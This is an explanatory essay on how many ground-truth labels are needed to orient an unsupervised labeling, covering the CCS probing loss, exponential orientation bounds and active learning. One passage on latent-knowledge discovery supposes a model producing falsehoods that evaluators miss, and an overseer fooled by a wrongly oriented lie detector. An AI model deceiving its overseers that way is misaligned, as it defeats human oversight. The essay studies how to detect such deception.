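# How few ground-truth labels suffice to orient an unsupervised labeling

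## What an unsupervised labeling leaves undecided

Unsupervised learning is the part of machine learning that looks for structure in data without any correct answers to learn from. An unsupervised program might sort 1,000 factual statements, half of them true, into two piles that separate nearly all the true statements from nearly all the false ones. Its output still wouldn't show which pile contains the mostly true statements, so anyone who wants to use the result would have to get that information from somewhere else.

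A *partition* is a division of items into groups without class names. Its *orientation* is the assignment of class names to those groups. With two groups, this is a single binary choice, also called the sign. An *anchor label* is a label from outside the unsupervised method, such as the verdict on one statement that somebody has looked up in an encyclopedia. Anchor labels fix the orientation or, when the method produces several rival labelings, help choose among them. In good cases, very few anchor labels are enough.

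Finding a partition, orienting it, and measuring its accuracy are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Finding the partition requires unlabeled data and an assumption about which items belong together. Orienting it requires outside information, sometimes just one fact. Measuring its accuracy also requires outside labels, normally many more than orienting it does. Estimating an accuracy of about 90 percent to within three percentage points, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, requires labels for nearly 400 statements.

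In *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, Dan, Liu and colleagues (2018) base their analysis on the difference between finding groups in the data and orienting them. (Semi-supervised learning combines a large stock of unlabeled data with a few labels.) Their procedure first fits a mixture model, which treats the unlabeled data as K overlapping clouds of points and uses the clouds to divide the space into K regions. A new item gets the number of the region it falls in. They call this number an "uninformative index", since region 3 could be any of the K classes. The labels are used only after this, to match classes to regions, and Dan and colleagues hold that this step requires labels even when the regions are already known.

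Deciding which pile holds the true statements takes outside information, but not necessarily a label. If 700 of the 1,000 statements had been true, and someone had known that, they could have identified the piles by their sizes, 700 and 300. *Exact Label Recovery in Euclidean Random Graphs* (2024) makes this precise for networks whose members belong to hidden communities. An observer who knows how large each community tends to be, and how its members tend to link, can rule out any renaming of the communities that would change those facts. Further study of the network can't rule out the other renamings. If there are two communities and they are alike in both respects, the observer can't rule out swapping their names, so the labeling is recoverable only "up to a global flip".

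### What a wrong orientation costs

*Partition accuracy* is the share of items that come out right once the partition has its best orientation. *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (2015) defines it for any number of groups, in effect as

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i = m(c_i)\}$$

where $l_i$ is the true class of item $i$, $c_i$ is the group it landed in, and $m$ runs over all the one-to-one ways to match groups with classes. The survey *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (2017) has the same idea under the name "agreement", and for a good reason: when the groups are alike, the actual labels are out of reach, but the partition may not be. The catch is in the maximum. Nobody can work out which matching is best without the true labels, so a partition accuracy always describes a method that has had help with its orientation.

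If the two piles have partition accuracy $a$, the right orientation labels a share $a$ of the statements correctly. The wrong orientation reverses every label, so its accuracy is $1 - a$. With 1,000 statements, this mistake reduces the number of correct labels from 600 to 400 at $a = 0.6$, and from 990 to 10 at $a = 0.99$. The drop in accuracy is $2a - 1$, so a reversed orientation does more damage when the partition is better. If a coin flip decides the orientation, the expected accuracy is $a/2 + (1-a)/2 = 1/2$, however good the partition is.

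Partition accuracy also slightly overstates how well bad methods do. It counts whichever of the two orientations agrees better with the truth, so the score for two groups cannot fall below one half, and a labeling made by coin tosses averages about 52 percent on 400 items and 62 percent on ten. The overstatement is much larger when the classes are unequal in size. *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* gives the example of a population split 80 to 20, where random guesses in those proportions agree with the truth on 68 percent of items and putting every item in one group scores 80 percent.

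### A bit is not a label

There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 statements true or false. Each labeling and its reverse divide the statements into the same two unnamed piles, so there are $2^{999}$ possible partitions. If every labeling is equally likely beforehand, a complete labeling contains 1,000 bits of information. The partition supplies 999 of them, and the orientation, meaning which pile is true, supplies the remaining one.

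With K groups, the first group could take any of K names, the second any of the remaining K − 1, and so on, which gives K! possible orientations. The missing information is therefore $\log_2(K!)$ bits, or 2.6 bits for three groups, 21.8 for ten and about 525 for a hundred.

It is tempting to read "one bit" as "one label". Suppose $a = 0.9$, with errors equally common in both piles, and somebody looks up one statement from the left-hand pile and finds that it is true. Probably the left-hand pile is the true one. But one statement in ten sits in the wrong pile, and if this is such a statement, then a perfectly correct label points to the wrong orientation. When both orientations are equally likely at the start, the label carries $1 - H(a)$ bits about which of them is right, where

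$$H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

is the entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. At $a = 0.9$ one label is worth 0.53 bits. At $a = 0.6$ it is worth 0.03, and at $a = 0.5$ nothing at all. The quality of the partition sets the price of orienting it.

Naming the groups in a perfect partition into ten takes nine labels, even when someone chooses which items to check. Seven labels would cover the missing $\log_2(10!) = 21.8$ bits if each carried the full $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits, but only the first one does. If someone checks one item from each group in turn, the first answer picks out one of ten names, the second picks out one of nine, and so on until the ninth picks out one of two and is worth a single bit. The tenth group gets its name by elimination. Labeling randomly drawn items usually takes more than nine labels, because some of the items fall in groups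 that already have names.

### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

This matters because AI safety researchers worry that people will at some point be unable to supply many good labels. *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) describes the obvious way to make a language model truthful, which is to train it toward text that human evaluators believe. This goes wrong once the model can make claims too complicated for the evaluators to assess, because it either sticks to what people can check or produces falsehoods that they miss. An unsupervised method isn't inherently limited by what people can check. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the existing unsupervised methods, but grants that supervised ones need accurate human labels "even in the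 case of superhuman models". If people only had to supply one bit, they could determine it from questions they can answer and then use the result on questions they can't. Whether one bit is enough is disputed, and if people got it wrong, an overseer with an otherwise excellent lie detector would believe the model's lies.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It works on a language model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. CCS uses *contrast pairs*. A contrast pair is one question written out twice, once with each of its two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The half that ends in "Yes" is written $x^+$ and the half that ends in "No" is written $x^-$. The method relies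 on the fact that, for a clear-cut question, exactly one of the two is true.

The halves also differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth, namely their last word. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues average the activations over all the "Yes" halves and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" halves. On top of the result they put a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and squashes the total into a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that $x$ is true. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

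$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so there is also a confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The answer to a question comes from averaging the trained probe's two estimates, $\tilde p = \tfrac12\left[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\right]$, and a value above 0.5 is supposed to mean "Yes".

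Swapping the two halves of every pair does not change the loss, because neither the sum $p(x^+) + p(x^-)$ nor the smaller of the two numbers depends on their order. The swap does turn $\tilde p$ into $1 - \tilde p$, which flips every answer. The experimenter knows which half of each pair ends in "Yes", but the loss does not use that information.

Suppose the pairs stay the same but the probe is reversed, so that it outputs $1 - p$ instead of $p$. For this kind of probe, that only requires multiplying the weights and the constant by −1, so the reversed probe is always among the candidates. The consistency term becomes $[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)]^2$, which equals the original term. The confidence term now takes the smaller of $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. For a consistent probe, these equal $p(x^-)$ and $p(x^+)$, the same two numbers as before, so this term is also unchanged. For example, scores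 of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, as do scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A consistent probe that gets every statement right therefore has the same loss as its reverse, which gets every statement wrong.

For an inconsistent probe the tie can break, because the original confidence term rewards scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while the reversed scores, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, works out a case of the same lopsidedness: if a probe has to give every input the same score, the best score is 0.4 and not 0.5. There is no reason to expect a preference for low numbers to track the truth, so this is not a way to find the sign. Farquhar and colleagues remove it by taking the minimum over four numbers, $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. They prove that the corrected loss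 is identical for $p$ and $1 - p$ whether or not the probe is consistent. (Their proof also covers reversing the answers to any chosen subset of the questions, a much larger freedom, which lets in rival labelings that differ by more than a sign.)

These identities hold for each pair separately, and the loss is an average over pairs, so no amount of unlabeled data can choose the sign under this loss. More data may well improve the partition, but the wrong sign would then mislabel more examples. Better optimization doesn't choose the sign either. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recast the search as an eigenvalue problem, a standard piece of linear algebra with an exact solution, and get similar accuracy without the dependence on random starting weights. But if a vector $v$ solves an eigenvalue problem, so does $-v$.

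Burns and colleagues note that the loss does not specify which side of 0.5 means "Yes", and they sketch in an appendix how one might settle this without labels. They had also balanced the two answers in each dataset, so the relative size of the two groups does not reveal which is which. For their evaluations they scored both orientations on the test set and kept the better one, so their published CCS accuracies are partition accuracies. Roger notes that swapping the predictions whenever accuracy falls below 50 percent extracts "one bit of information" from the test labels.

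## Two classes: how quickly a few labels settle the orientation

Burns and colleagues used the labels of an entire test set to get their one bit, many more than they needed. For two classes, Castelli and Cover (1995) showed in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples* that the chance of a wrong orientation falls exponentially with the number of labels, so a handful is enough to orient a good partition.

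### A test between two hypotheses

Suppose a program gives every statement in a collection a numerical score $x$. The collection has two parts. Part 1 holds either all the true statements or all the false ones, and part 2 holds the rest. Scores follow the probability density $f_1$ in part 1 and $f_2$ in part 2. If a share $\eta$ of all statements belongs to part 1, the scores as a whole follow the mixture $\eta f_1 + (1-\eta) f_2$.

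Mey and Loog (2020) explain in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* that Castelli and Cover assume this mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that only one pair of parts, with one pair of weights, could have produced it. Castelli and Cover also assume an infinite supply of unlabeled items, so an observer can work out $f_1$, $f_2$ and $\eta$ exactly but still cannot tell which part is the true one.

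That leaves two hypotheses, and labels can decide between them. Suppose somebody checks a statement with score $x$ and finds it true. If part 1 is the true part, the likelihood of drawing such a statement is $\eta f_1(x)$. If part 2 is the true part, the likelihood is $(1-\eta) f_2(x)$. For a false statement, the two expressions are swapped. For each hypothesis, the observer multiplies the likelihoods over all $n$ labeled statements, then picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

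It isn't hard to bound how often this goes wrong. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the two products. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the test errs with probability $\tfrac12\int \min(P, Q)$, because it always sides with the larger one. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the error is at most $\tfrac12\int\sqrt{PQ}$. Since the labeled items are independent, this integral splits into $n$ identical factors, and the error is at most $\tfrac12\rho^n$, where

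$$\rho = \underbrace{\int\!\sqrt{\eta f_1\,(1-\eta) f_2}\,dx}_{\text{item is true}} + \underbrace{\int\!\sqrt{(1-\eta) f_2\,\eta f_1}\,dx}_{\text{item is false}} = 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\!\sqrt{f_1(x) f_2(x)}\,dx.$$

The two hypotheses mirror each other, and because of this symmetry no faster exponential rate is possible. Castelli and Cover's theorem concerns the *excess risk*, which is the observer's error rate $R_n$ after $n$ labels minus $R^*$, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. In the form that Mey and Loog give, it reads

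$$R_n - R^* \le e^{-nZ + o(n)}, \qquad Z = -\log\left(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\!\sqrt{f_1(x) f_2(x)}\,dx\right),$$

where $o(n)$ is a correction that becomes negligible next to $n$. So $Z$ is just $-\log\rho$, and each extra label multiplies the excess risk by roughly $\rho$.

The integral in $\rho$ measures how much the two parts overlap. It equals 1 if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same and 0 if they have no scores in common, in which case a single label is enough to orient the labeling. The factor in front, $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, equals 1 when the parts are equally large and 0.6 when they are split 90 to 10. Unequal sizes help because the frequencies of the labels then carry information about the orientation, even without the scores. If nine statements in ten belong to part 1, and most of the statements somebody checks are true, part 1 is probably the true part, whatever the individual scores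 were.

### What the first label buys

When the parts overlap, $R^*$ is above zero, because even an observer with the right orientation misjudges items whose scores are typical of the other part. The best partition has accuracy $1 - R^*$.

A guessed orientation gives an expected error of one half. Now give the observer one label. The likelihood test assigns the labeled item to the part that more probably produced its score and gives that part the item's class. This assignment is wrong with probability $R^*$, since it is the same judgement that the best classifier makes about any item. The error on a new item is $R^*$ if the orientation comes out right and $1 - R^*$ if it doesn't. The expected error after one label is therefore

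$$(1 - R^*)\,R^* + R^*\,(1 - R^*) = 2R^*(1 - R^*),$$

which is less than twice the lowest achievable error. One label takes the observer from a coin flip to within a factor of two of the best possible classifier. More generally, if $e_n$ is the chance of a wrong orientation after $n$ labels, the expected error is $R^* + e_n(1 - 2R^*)$.

Suppose the scores of false and true statements follow Gaussians with means −1 and +1, each with variance 1 and equal weight. The best classifier puts the boundary at zero, and its error rate $R^*$ is about 0.159. With one label, the expected error rate is $2 \times 0.159 \times 0.841$, or about 0.267. The overlap integral is $e^{-1/2}$, so $\rho$ is about 0.607.

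One can also calculate the exact chance of a wrong orientation in this example. The likelihood test amounts to reversing the sign of the score of each labeled statement that is false, adding up the scores of all the labeled statements, and checking whether the total is positive. Each term has mean 1 and variance 1, so the total is negative with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

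| Labels | Chance of a wrong orientation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.267 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 0.212 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.187 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.159 |

The early labels reduce the chance of a wrong orientation somewhat more than a factor of 0.607 would. The second label halves it, and the tenth multiplies it by 0.58. This factor rises towards 0.607 as $n$ grows.

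The example is fairly easy, though. If the centers sit at distance $s$ from the midpoint instead of distance 1, the chance of a wrong orientation is $\Phi(-s\sqrt n)$, so halving the separation quadruples the number of labels needed for the same chance of error. Reducing this chance to 5 percent takes 3 labels at $s = 1$, 11 at $s = 0.5$ and 44 at $s = 0.25$. At $s = 0.25$, the parts overlap so heavily that the best classifier is wrong 40 percent of the time.

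### Unknown proportions and finite data

Castelli and Cover's sequel, *The Relative Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Samples in Pattern Recognition with an Unknown Mixing Parameter* (1996), drops the unrealistic assumption of infinitely many unlabeled items. Here the observer knows the two densities but doesn't know the proportion $\eta$ in which they are mixed, or which density belongs to which class. In *On semi-supervised learning* (2018), Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Sued write the problem with two unknowns, a proportion between 0 and 1 and an orientation parameter that is either 0 or 1.

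Unlabeled items reveal the proportion, and labels reveal the orientation. With $u$ unlabeled items and $n$ labels, the excess risk is

$$O\!\left(\frac1u\right) + e^{-nZ + o(n)},$$

according to Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, with the same $Z$ as before. (The result requires $u$ to grow faster than roughly the cube of $n$.) The first term comes from a slightly misplaced boundary. An estimate of $\eta$ from $u$ items is typically off by about $1/\sqrt u$, and the boundary moves by a similar amount. The items in the strip between the right boundary and the misplaced one are nearly toss-ups, so getting them wrong costs about $1/\sqrt u$ each. A narrow strip times a small cost gives $1/u$.

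The larger term dominates the error, and the two are about equal when $n$ is near $\log(u)/Z$. In the bell-curve example, that is 14 labels for a thousand unlabeled items and 28 for a million. These figures ignore the constants, but they show how slowly the number of labels needed grows with the number of unlabeled items.

Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1995), in *Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples*, give the observer less to start with. The data come from two equally common Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, and the observer has to find their centers too. As Sinha and Belkin restate the theorem, the observer gets within a factor of $1 + c\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable error, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, given

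$$O\!\left(\log\frac1\delta\right) \text{ labels} \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^3\delta}\left(d\log\frac1\varepsilon + \log\frac1\delta\right)\right) \text{ unlabeled items.}$$

The number of labels needed does not depend on the precision $\varepsilon$ or the dimension $d$. A more precise boundary, or more measurements per item, requires more unlabeled items. The labels only have to make a wrong orientation unlikely, and adding a fixed number of them divides $\delta$ by a fixed factor.

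### What "exponentially more valuable" means

Thomas Cover had asked how many unlabeled examples one labeled example is worth. Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1994) answered in *The Complexity of Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* that it takes roughly exponentially more unlabeled examples than labeled ones to reduce error by the same amount.

The claim only compares how quickly the two terms in the excess risk shrink. Reducing the orientation term from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about twice as many labels, while reducing the $1/u$ term by the same factor takes a hundred times as many unlabeled items. It doesn't mean that one label can always be replaced by some fixed number of unlabeled items. No number of unlabeled items can replace the first label, but with thirty labels and a thousand unlabeled items, the orientation in the bell-curve example is all but certain, and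 a thirty-first label barely improves it.

The exponential phase covers only the first few labels, which name the regions. Further labels can still help to locate the boundary between the regions, but Sinha and Belkin show that progress is then much slower. The excess risk falls roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

*Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this for two Gaussian clouds whose centers lie at distance $s$ from the midpoint. It analyzes two-stage methods, which find a boundary from unlabeled data and then use the labels only to choose between that boundary and its reverse. The possibility of a wrong choice adds an error term of order $e^{-ns^2/2}$, which is $0.607^n$ at $s = 1$, as in the example above. If the estimated boundary is tilted, each label reduces the error slightly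 less. About $2\log(u)/s^2$ labels bring this term down to the level of the boundary's own error. A two-stage method wastes any labels beyond that, because it never uses labels to move the boundary.

The extra labels could instead have been used to find the boundary. Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for a given $s$, no method can achieve an excess risk that scales better than $d/(n + s^2u)$. One label therefore helps locate the boundary about as much as $1/s^2$ unlabeled items, which is roughly one item at $s = 1$ and a hundred at $s = 0.1$. The advantage of a label here is not exponential, but labels are still worth using this way. In an experiment by Țifrea and colleagues with 20 labels and 2,000 unlabeled points, a suitably weighted average of a classifier trained on the labels and a two-stage classifier beat both at every separation they tried.

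### Orienting a fixed partition by majority vote

An observer who knows the densities can weigh each label by where the item lies. In the bell-curve example, a statement with score 2 comes from the right-hand part with probability 0.98, and one with score 0.2 with probability 0.60, so a label on the first is much better evidence. Often, though, the observer has only two piles and no densities, and the natural approach is to take a vote among the labels.

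Draw $n$ anchors at random from a large collection and look each one up, without error. Each anchor votes for the orientation that would label it correctly, so a true statement in the left pile and a false statement in the right pile vote the same way. If the partition accuracy is $a$, each vote is right with probability $a$. For odd $n$, the majority picks the wrong orientation with probability

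$$P_{\text{wrong}}(n, a) = \sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{n-k},$$

which is the chance that fewer than half of the votes are right.

| Partition accuracy | 1 anchor | 3 anchors | 5 anchors | Anchors for a failure rate of about 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 7 |
| 0.712 | 28.8% | 20.1% | 14.8% | about 13 |
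| 0.6 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | about 270 |

If a coin flip breaks ties, adding one anchor to an odd number of anchors doesn't lower the failure rate. Two anchors either agree or cancel out, and they fail exactly as often as one. Likewise, four fail exactly as often as three.

For an accuracy $a$ not far above one half, the number of anchors needed for a 5 percent failure rate is close to $2.7/(2a-1)^2$. Going from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the margin over chance, so it takes about four times as many anchors. The failure rate still falls exponentially at 0.55, but slowly. Once there are many anchors, each additional one multiplies the failure rate by about $2\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, which is 0.995 at an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.6 at an accuracy of 0.9.

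Voting also discards information whenever the densities are known. The partition in the bell-curve example has an accuracy of 0.841. With three labels, voting orients it wrongly 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for the test that uses the scores. With five labels, the rates are 3.1 and 1.3 percent. In the long run, voting needs about 1.6 times as many labels because it gives an item near the boundary the same weight as one far from it.

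The expected loss is the chance of a wrong orientation times the resulting drop in accuracy, $2a - 1$. With three anchors, this is 2.2 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.9, 8.5 at 0.712 and 4.3 at 0.55. A shortage of anchors hurts middling partitions most, because a wrong orientation is more likely than for accurate partitions and lowers accuracy more than for poor ones.

This also explains a caveat in Mey and Loog's survey. They report a 2007 theorem of Rigollet's about majority votes taken separately in each cluster, in which the loss falls as $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. Here $\delta$ is the gap between the cluster's majority and minority shares, scaled by the cluster's size. The bound is exponential for any fixed $\delta$ above zero, but no single exponential rate holds for every such $\delta$. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, the ordinary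 rate for learning from labels. Guaranteeing that a few ground-truth labels will suffice therefore requires knowing beforehand that the partition is well above chance.

### What the theory takes for granted

These results rest on strong assumptions, and requiring an identified mixture is already a strong one. For example, scores spread evenly over an interval could be a mixture of its left and right halves, or of its middle and its two ends, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which. The Gaussian results avoid this problem by assuming the shape of the parts in advance. Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, accepts that naming the regions is easy once they are found, but considers Castelli and Cover's assumptions too strong to be met in practice.

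The parts of the mixture must also match the classes. Sinha and Belkin find that if the true densities differ slightly from the assumed ones, the excess risk falls exponentially only until it is about as large as the mismatch. A real mixture can also divide the statements by something other than truth, such as topic, in which case the few labels orient the wrong partition.

The formulas assume that the labeled items are drawn at random from the same collection as the unlabeled ones. Someone who picks them by hand can do better, for instance by choosing statements with extreme scores, or much worse. Cholaquidis and colleagues study a method that starts from a small labeled set and spreads the labels from neighbor to neighbor. They prove that it eventually matches the best classifier, however small the starting set, provided that there is a starting item well inside each class's region and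 every starting label agrees with the best classifier's. When they tried the method on recordings of phonemes, the result depended heavily on which items they started from.

Finally, every label has to be correct. A correct label on an atypical item can mislead the observer, but random drawing makes such labels a minority that further labels will outweigh. The formulas do not, however, account for a labeler who gets the same kind of statement wrong every time.

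## Many classes, or several independent signs

Orienting a partition into K groups means using the labeled items to learn a *permutation*, a one-to-one matching of classes with groups. When there are only two groups, identifying the class of one also determines the class of the other, but with ten groups it still leaves 362,880 possible orientations.

### Two ways to learn a permutation

The likelihood test and the majority vote both carry over to K groups. In the version that Dan and colleagues analyze, *maximum likelihood* chooses the permutation under which the labeled items would have been most probable:

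$$\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\lambda_{\pi(Y_i)}\, f_{\pi(Y_i)}(X_i)\right)$$

Here $X_i$ is a labeled item, $Y_i$ is its class, and $\pi(Y_i)$ is the group that the permutation gives to that class. Group $b$ holds a share $\lambda_b$ of all items and has density $f_b$. The sum splits into a separate score for each pairing of a class with a group, so finding the best permutation is like assigning $K$ workers to $K$ jobs. The Hungarian algorithm does this in roughly $K^3$ steps, without trying every permutation.

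*Majority vote* does not use the densities. It assigns each group the most common class among that group's labeled items. Dan and colleagues count a tied vote or a group with no labeled items as a failure.

Their guarantees apply only if the right permutation leads the others by a positive margin, called the gap. For maximum likelihood, the gap $\Delta_{\text{MLE}}$ is the expected log-likelihood per label under the right permutation minus that under the best wrong one. For voting, the gap $\Delta_{\text{MV}}$ is the smallest difference, across groups, between the right class's share and the runner-up class's share. For two groups with the same accuracy $a$, it is $2a - 1$. The guarantees still hold if the fitted mixture's boundaries are somewhat misplaced, as long as the gap stays above zero.

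Suppose that the K classes are equally common or, for voting, that the K groups are equally large. Corollaries 4.5 and 4.6 then guarantee the right permutation with probability at least $1 - \delta$, given

$$n \ge K\log\frac{K}{\delta}\left[1 + \frac{4}{\beta}\right] \text{ (likelihood)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge K\log\frac{K}{\delta}\left[1 + \frac{18}{\Delta_{\text{MV}}^2}\right] \text{ (voting)}$$

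random labels. The number $\beta$ depends on $\Delta_{\text{MLE}}$ and on how much the log-densities vary, and it is hard to work out even for two Gaussians. The voting formula is easier to use. For ten groups and $\delta = 0.05$, it asks for about 1,000 labels if every group is pure and about 3,900 if the gap is 0.5.

If the gap stays the same as K grows, the number of labels grows like $K \log K$. A NeurIPS reviewer of Dan and colleagues' *The Sample Complexity of Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2018) found it counterintuitive that the gap should be unrelated to the number of classes. The doubt seems fair, at least for voting, because the worst group sets the gap, and more classes mean more chances for one group to be bad.

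Suppose nine of ten groups are pure, but in the tenth the right class holds 45 percent of the items and the runner-up 40 percent. Getting the tenth group's vote right 95 percent of the time takes about 900 labels from that group, or 9,000 drawn at random from the whole collection. A method that has to use each class exactly once needs only a few dozen labels to name all ten groups, because the runner-up already has a group of its own.

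### Waiting for a label from every group

Even if ten groups are equally large and perfectly pure, random labels take a while to reach them all. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, named after a shopper who wants one of each coupon that a manufacturer hides in its cereal boxes. The first label always lands in a new group. After that, the chance of landing in a new group is 9 in 10, so the second group takes 10/9 draws on average, the third takes 10/8, and so on. The average total is

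$$10\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 29.3.$$

Finding the last group takes ten of these draws on average. If the list of classes is complete, the last group can be named by elimination, which reduces the average to about 19.3 draws. That is still about twice the nine labels that are enough when someone chooses which items to label.

| Equal, pure groups | Random labels, on average, to see every group | Random labels, on average, if elimination names the last group | Chosen labels |
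|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| 100 | 519 | 419 | 99 |

Unlucky runs take more labels, so a 95 percent chance of naming all ten groups requires 51 random labels without elimination and 31 with it. The voting formula gives 1,000 for the same situation, so it is a better guide to how the number of labels grows than to the number itself.

Dan and colleagues write their result as $\Omega(K \log K)$, which can mislead because $\Omega$ usually marks the number of labels that any method needs. Their theorems prove that this many labels are *sufficient*, which is normally written $O(K \log K)$, and they describe the theorems as giving upper bounds. The coupon calculation shows that random labeling can't do much better when the groups are equal in size, but that limit doesn't apply to someone who chooses which items to label.

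Dan and colleagues drew up to 99 labels at a time from artificial mixtures and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated each run 50 times. Maximum likelihood recovered the whole permutation nearly every time with fewer than 20 labels on the artificial data and fewer than 40 on the digits. The figure of 20 can only apply to the smaller mixtures, because some had 16 groups, and matching 16 equal groups that don't overlap takes 38 random labels on average, even when the last group is inferred by elimination. With 16 groups, maximum likelihood was the only method that found the right permutation more than half the time.

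Dan and colleagues attribute the advantage of maximum likelihood to its use of the densities, but elimination must account for some of it too. Forty random labels include all ten digits only 86 percent of the time, so voting would fail at least 14 percent of the time even on a perfect partition. Maximum likelihood needs labels for only nine digits, because it can assign the tenth by elimination, and forty random labels include at least nine digits more than 99 percent of the time.

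In a separate test with two heavily overlapping Gaussians, voting needed about four times as many labels as maximum likelihood. The ratio was only 1.6 for the two-class vote above because that vote pooled all the labels to make one decision. Here each group votes separately with half of the labels, and both votes must be correct. At a 5 percent failure rate, this raises the ratio to 4.4.

Random labeling takes many more labels when some classes are rare. Suppose one of ten groups holds 1 percent of the items and the other nine share the rest equally. Seeing all ten then takes about 104 random labels on average, compared with 29 if all ten were the same size. Elimination brings the average down to 24, because the rare group is usually the last one left and can be identified without being seen. If two groups hold 1 percent each, elimination can identify only one of them, so the other must still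 be seen. That takes a little over 50 labels, compared with about 150 to see both.

### Choosing which items to label

Someone who knows the groups can skip the waiting by labeling one item from each. This is a large part of why a tiny budget works in *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022). Its method, TypiClust, divides the unlabeled items into as many clusters as there are labels available, then selects the item in the densest part of each cluster for labeling. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a semi-supervised classifier given ten labels chosen this way reached 93.2 percent accuracy, an improvement of 39.4 percent over random selection.

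Ten labels drawn at random from ten equally common classes cover about 6.5 of the classes on average. A classifier that never predicts a class it has no label for would therefore average at most about 65 percent accuracy, even if its partition were perfect.

Choosing which items to label doesn't make the groups any purer, however. If 90 percent of each group's items belong to its main class, and someone labels one random item in each of ten groups, all ten labels match their groups' main classes only 35 percent of the time. Picking an item from the dense middle of the cluster should help, but TypiClust doesn't guarantee that such an item is typical of the cluster's main class.

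A later method from the same group does come with a bound on the error. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, draw a ball of fixed radius around each labeled item and give every other item the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. They prove that

$$\text{error} \le (1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity}),$$

where coverage is the share of items that lie in at least one ball, and purity is the share of items whose own ball would contain only one class. With coverage of 80 percent and purity of 95 percent, at most 25 percent of the items get a wrong label.

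Unlabeled data are enough to measure coverage. Finding the best set of items to label is too hard to do exactly, but a simple greedy procedure always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. Purity is harder to measure because it depends on the true classes. Yehuda and colleagues estimate it by treating clusters as classes, and choose the largest radius at which 95 percent of the balls look pure. The bound holds whatever the clusters look like, but the purity estimate used in it is only as good as the match between clusters and classes. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) notes that when labels are so few, holding some back to check the radius can badly hurt performance.

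*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) uses labels to choose among possible clusters, without assuming that the right ones are known in advance. The paper calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect that five clusters will need only five labels, since clusters can be impure and the data may cluster sensibly at several levels of detail. The method takes a tree of clusters, in which each cluster divides into two smaller ones. It starts with the whole collection as a single cluster and labels random items from it. When the labels show that a cluster is mixed and that its parts are purer, the method splits it. Further labels go mostly to clusters that still look mixed. At the end, each cluster takes the majority class of its labeled items.

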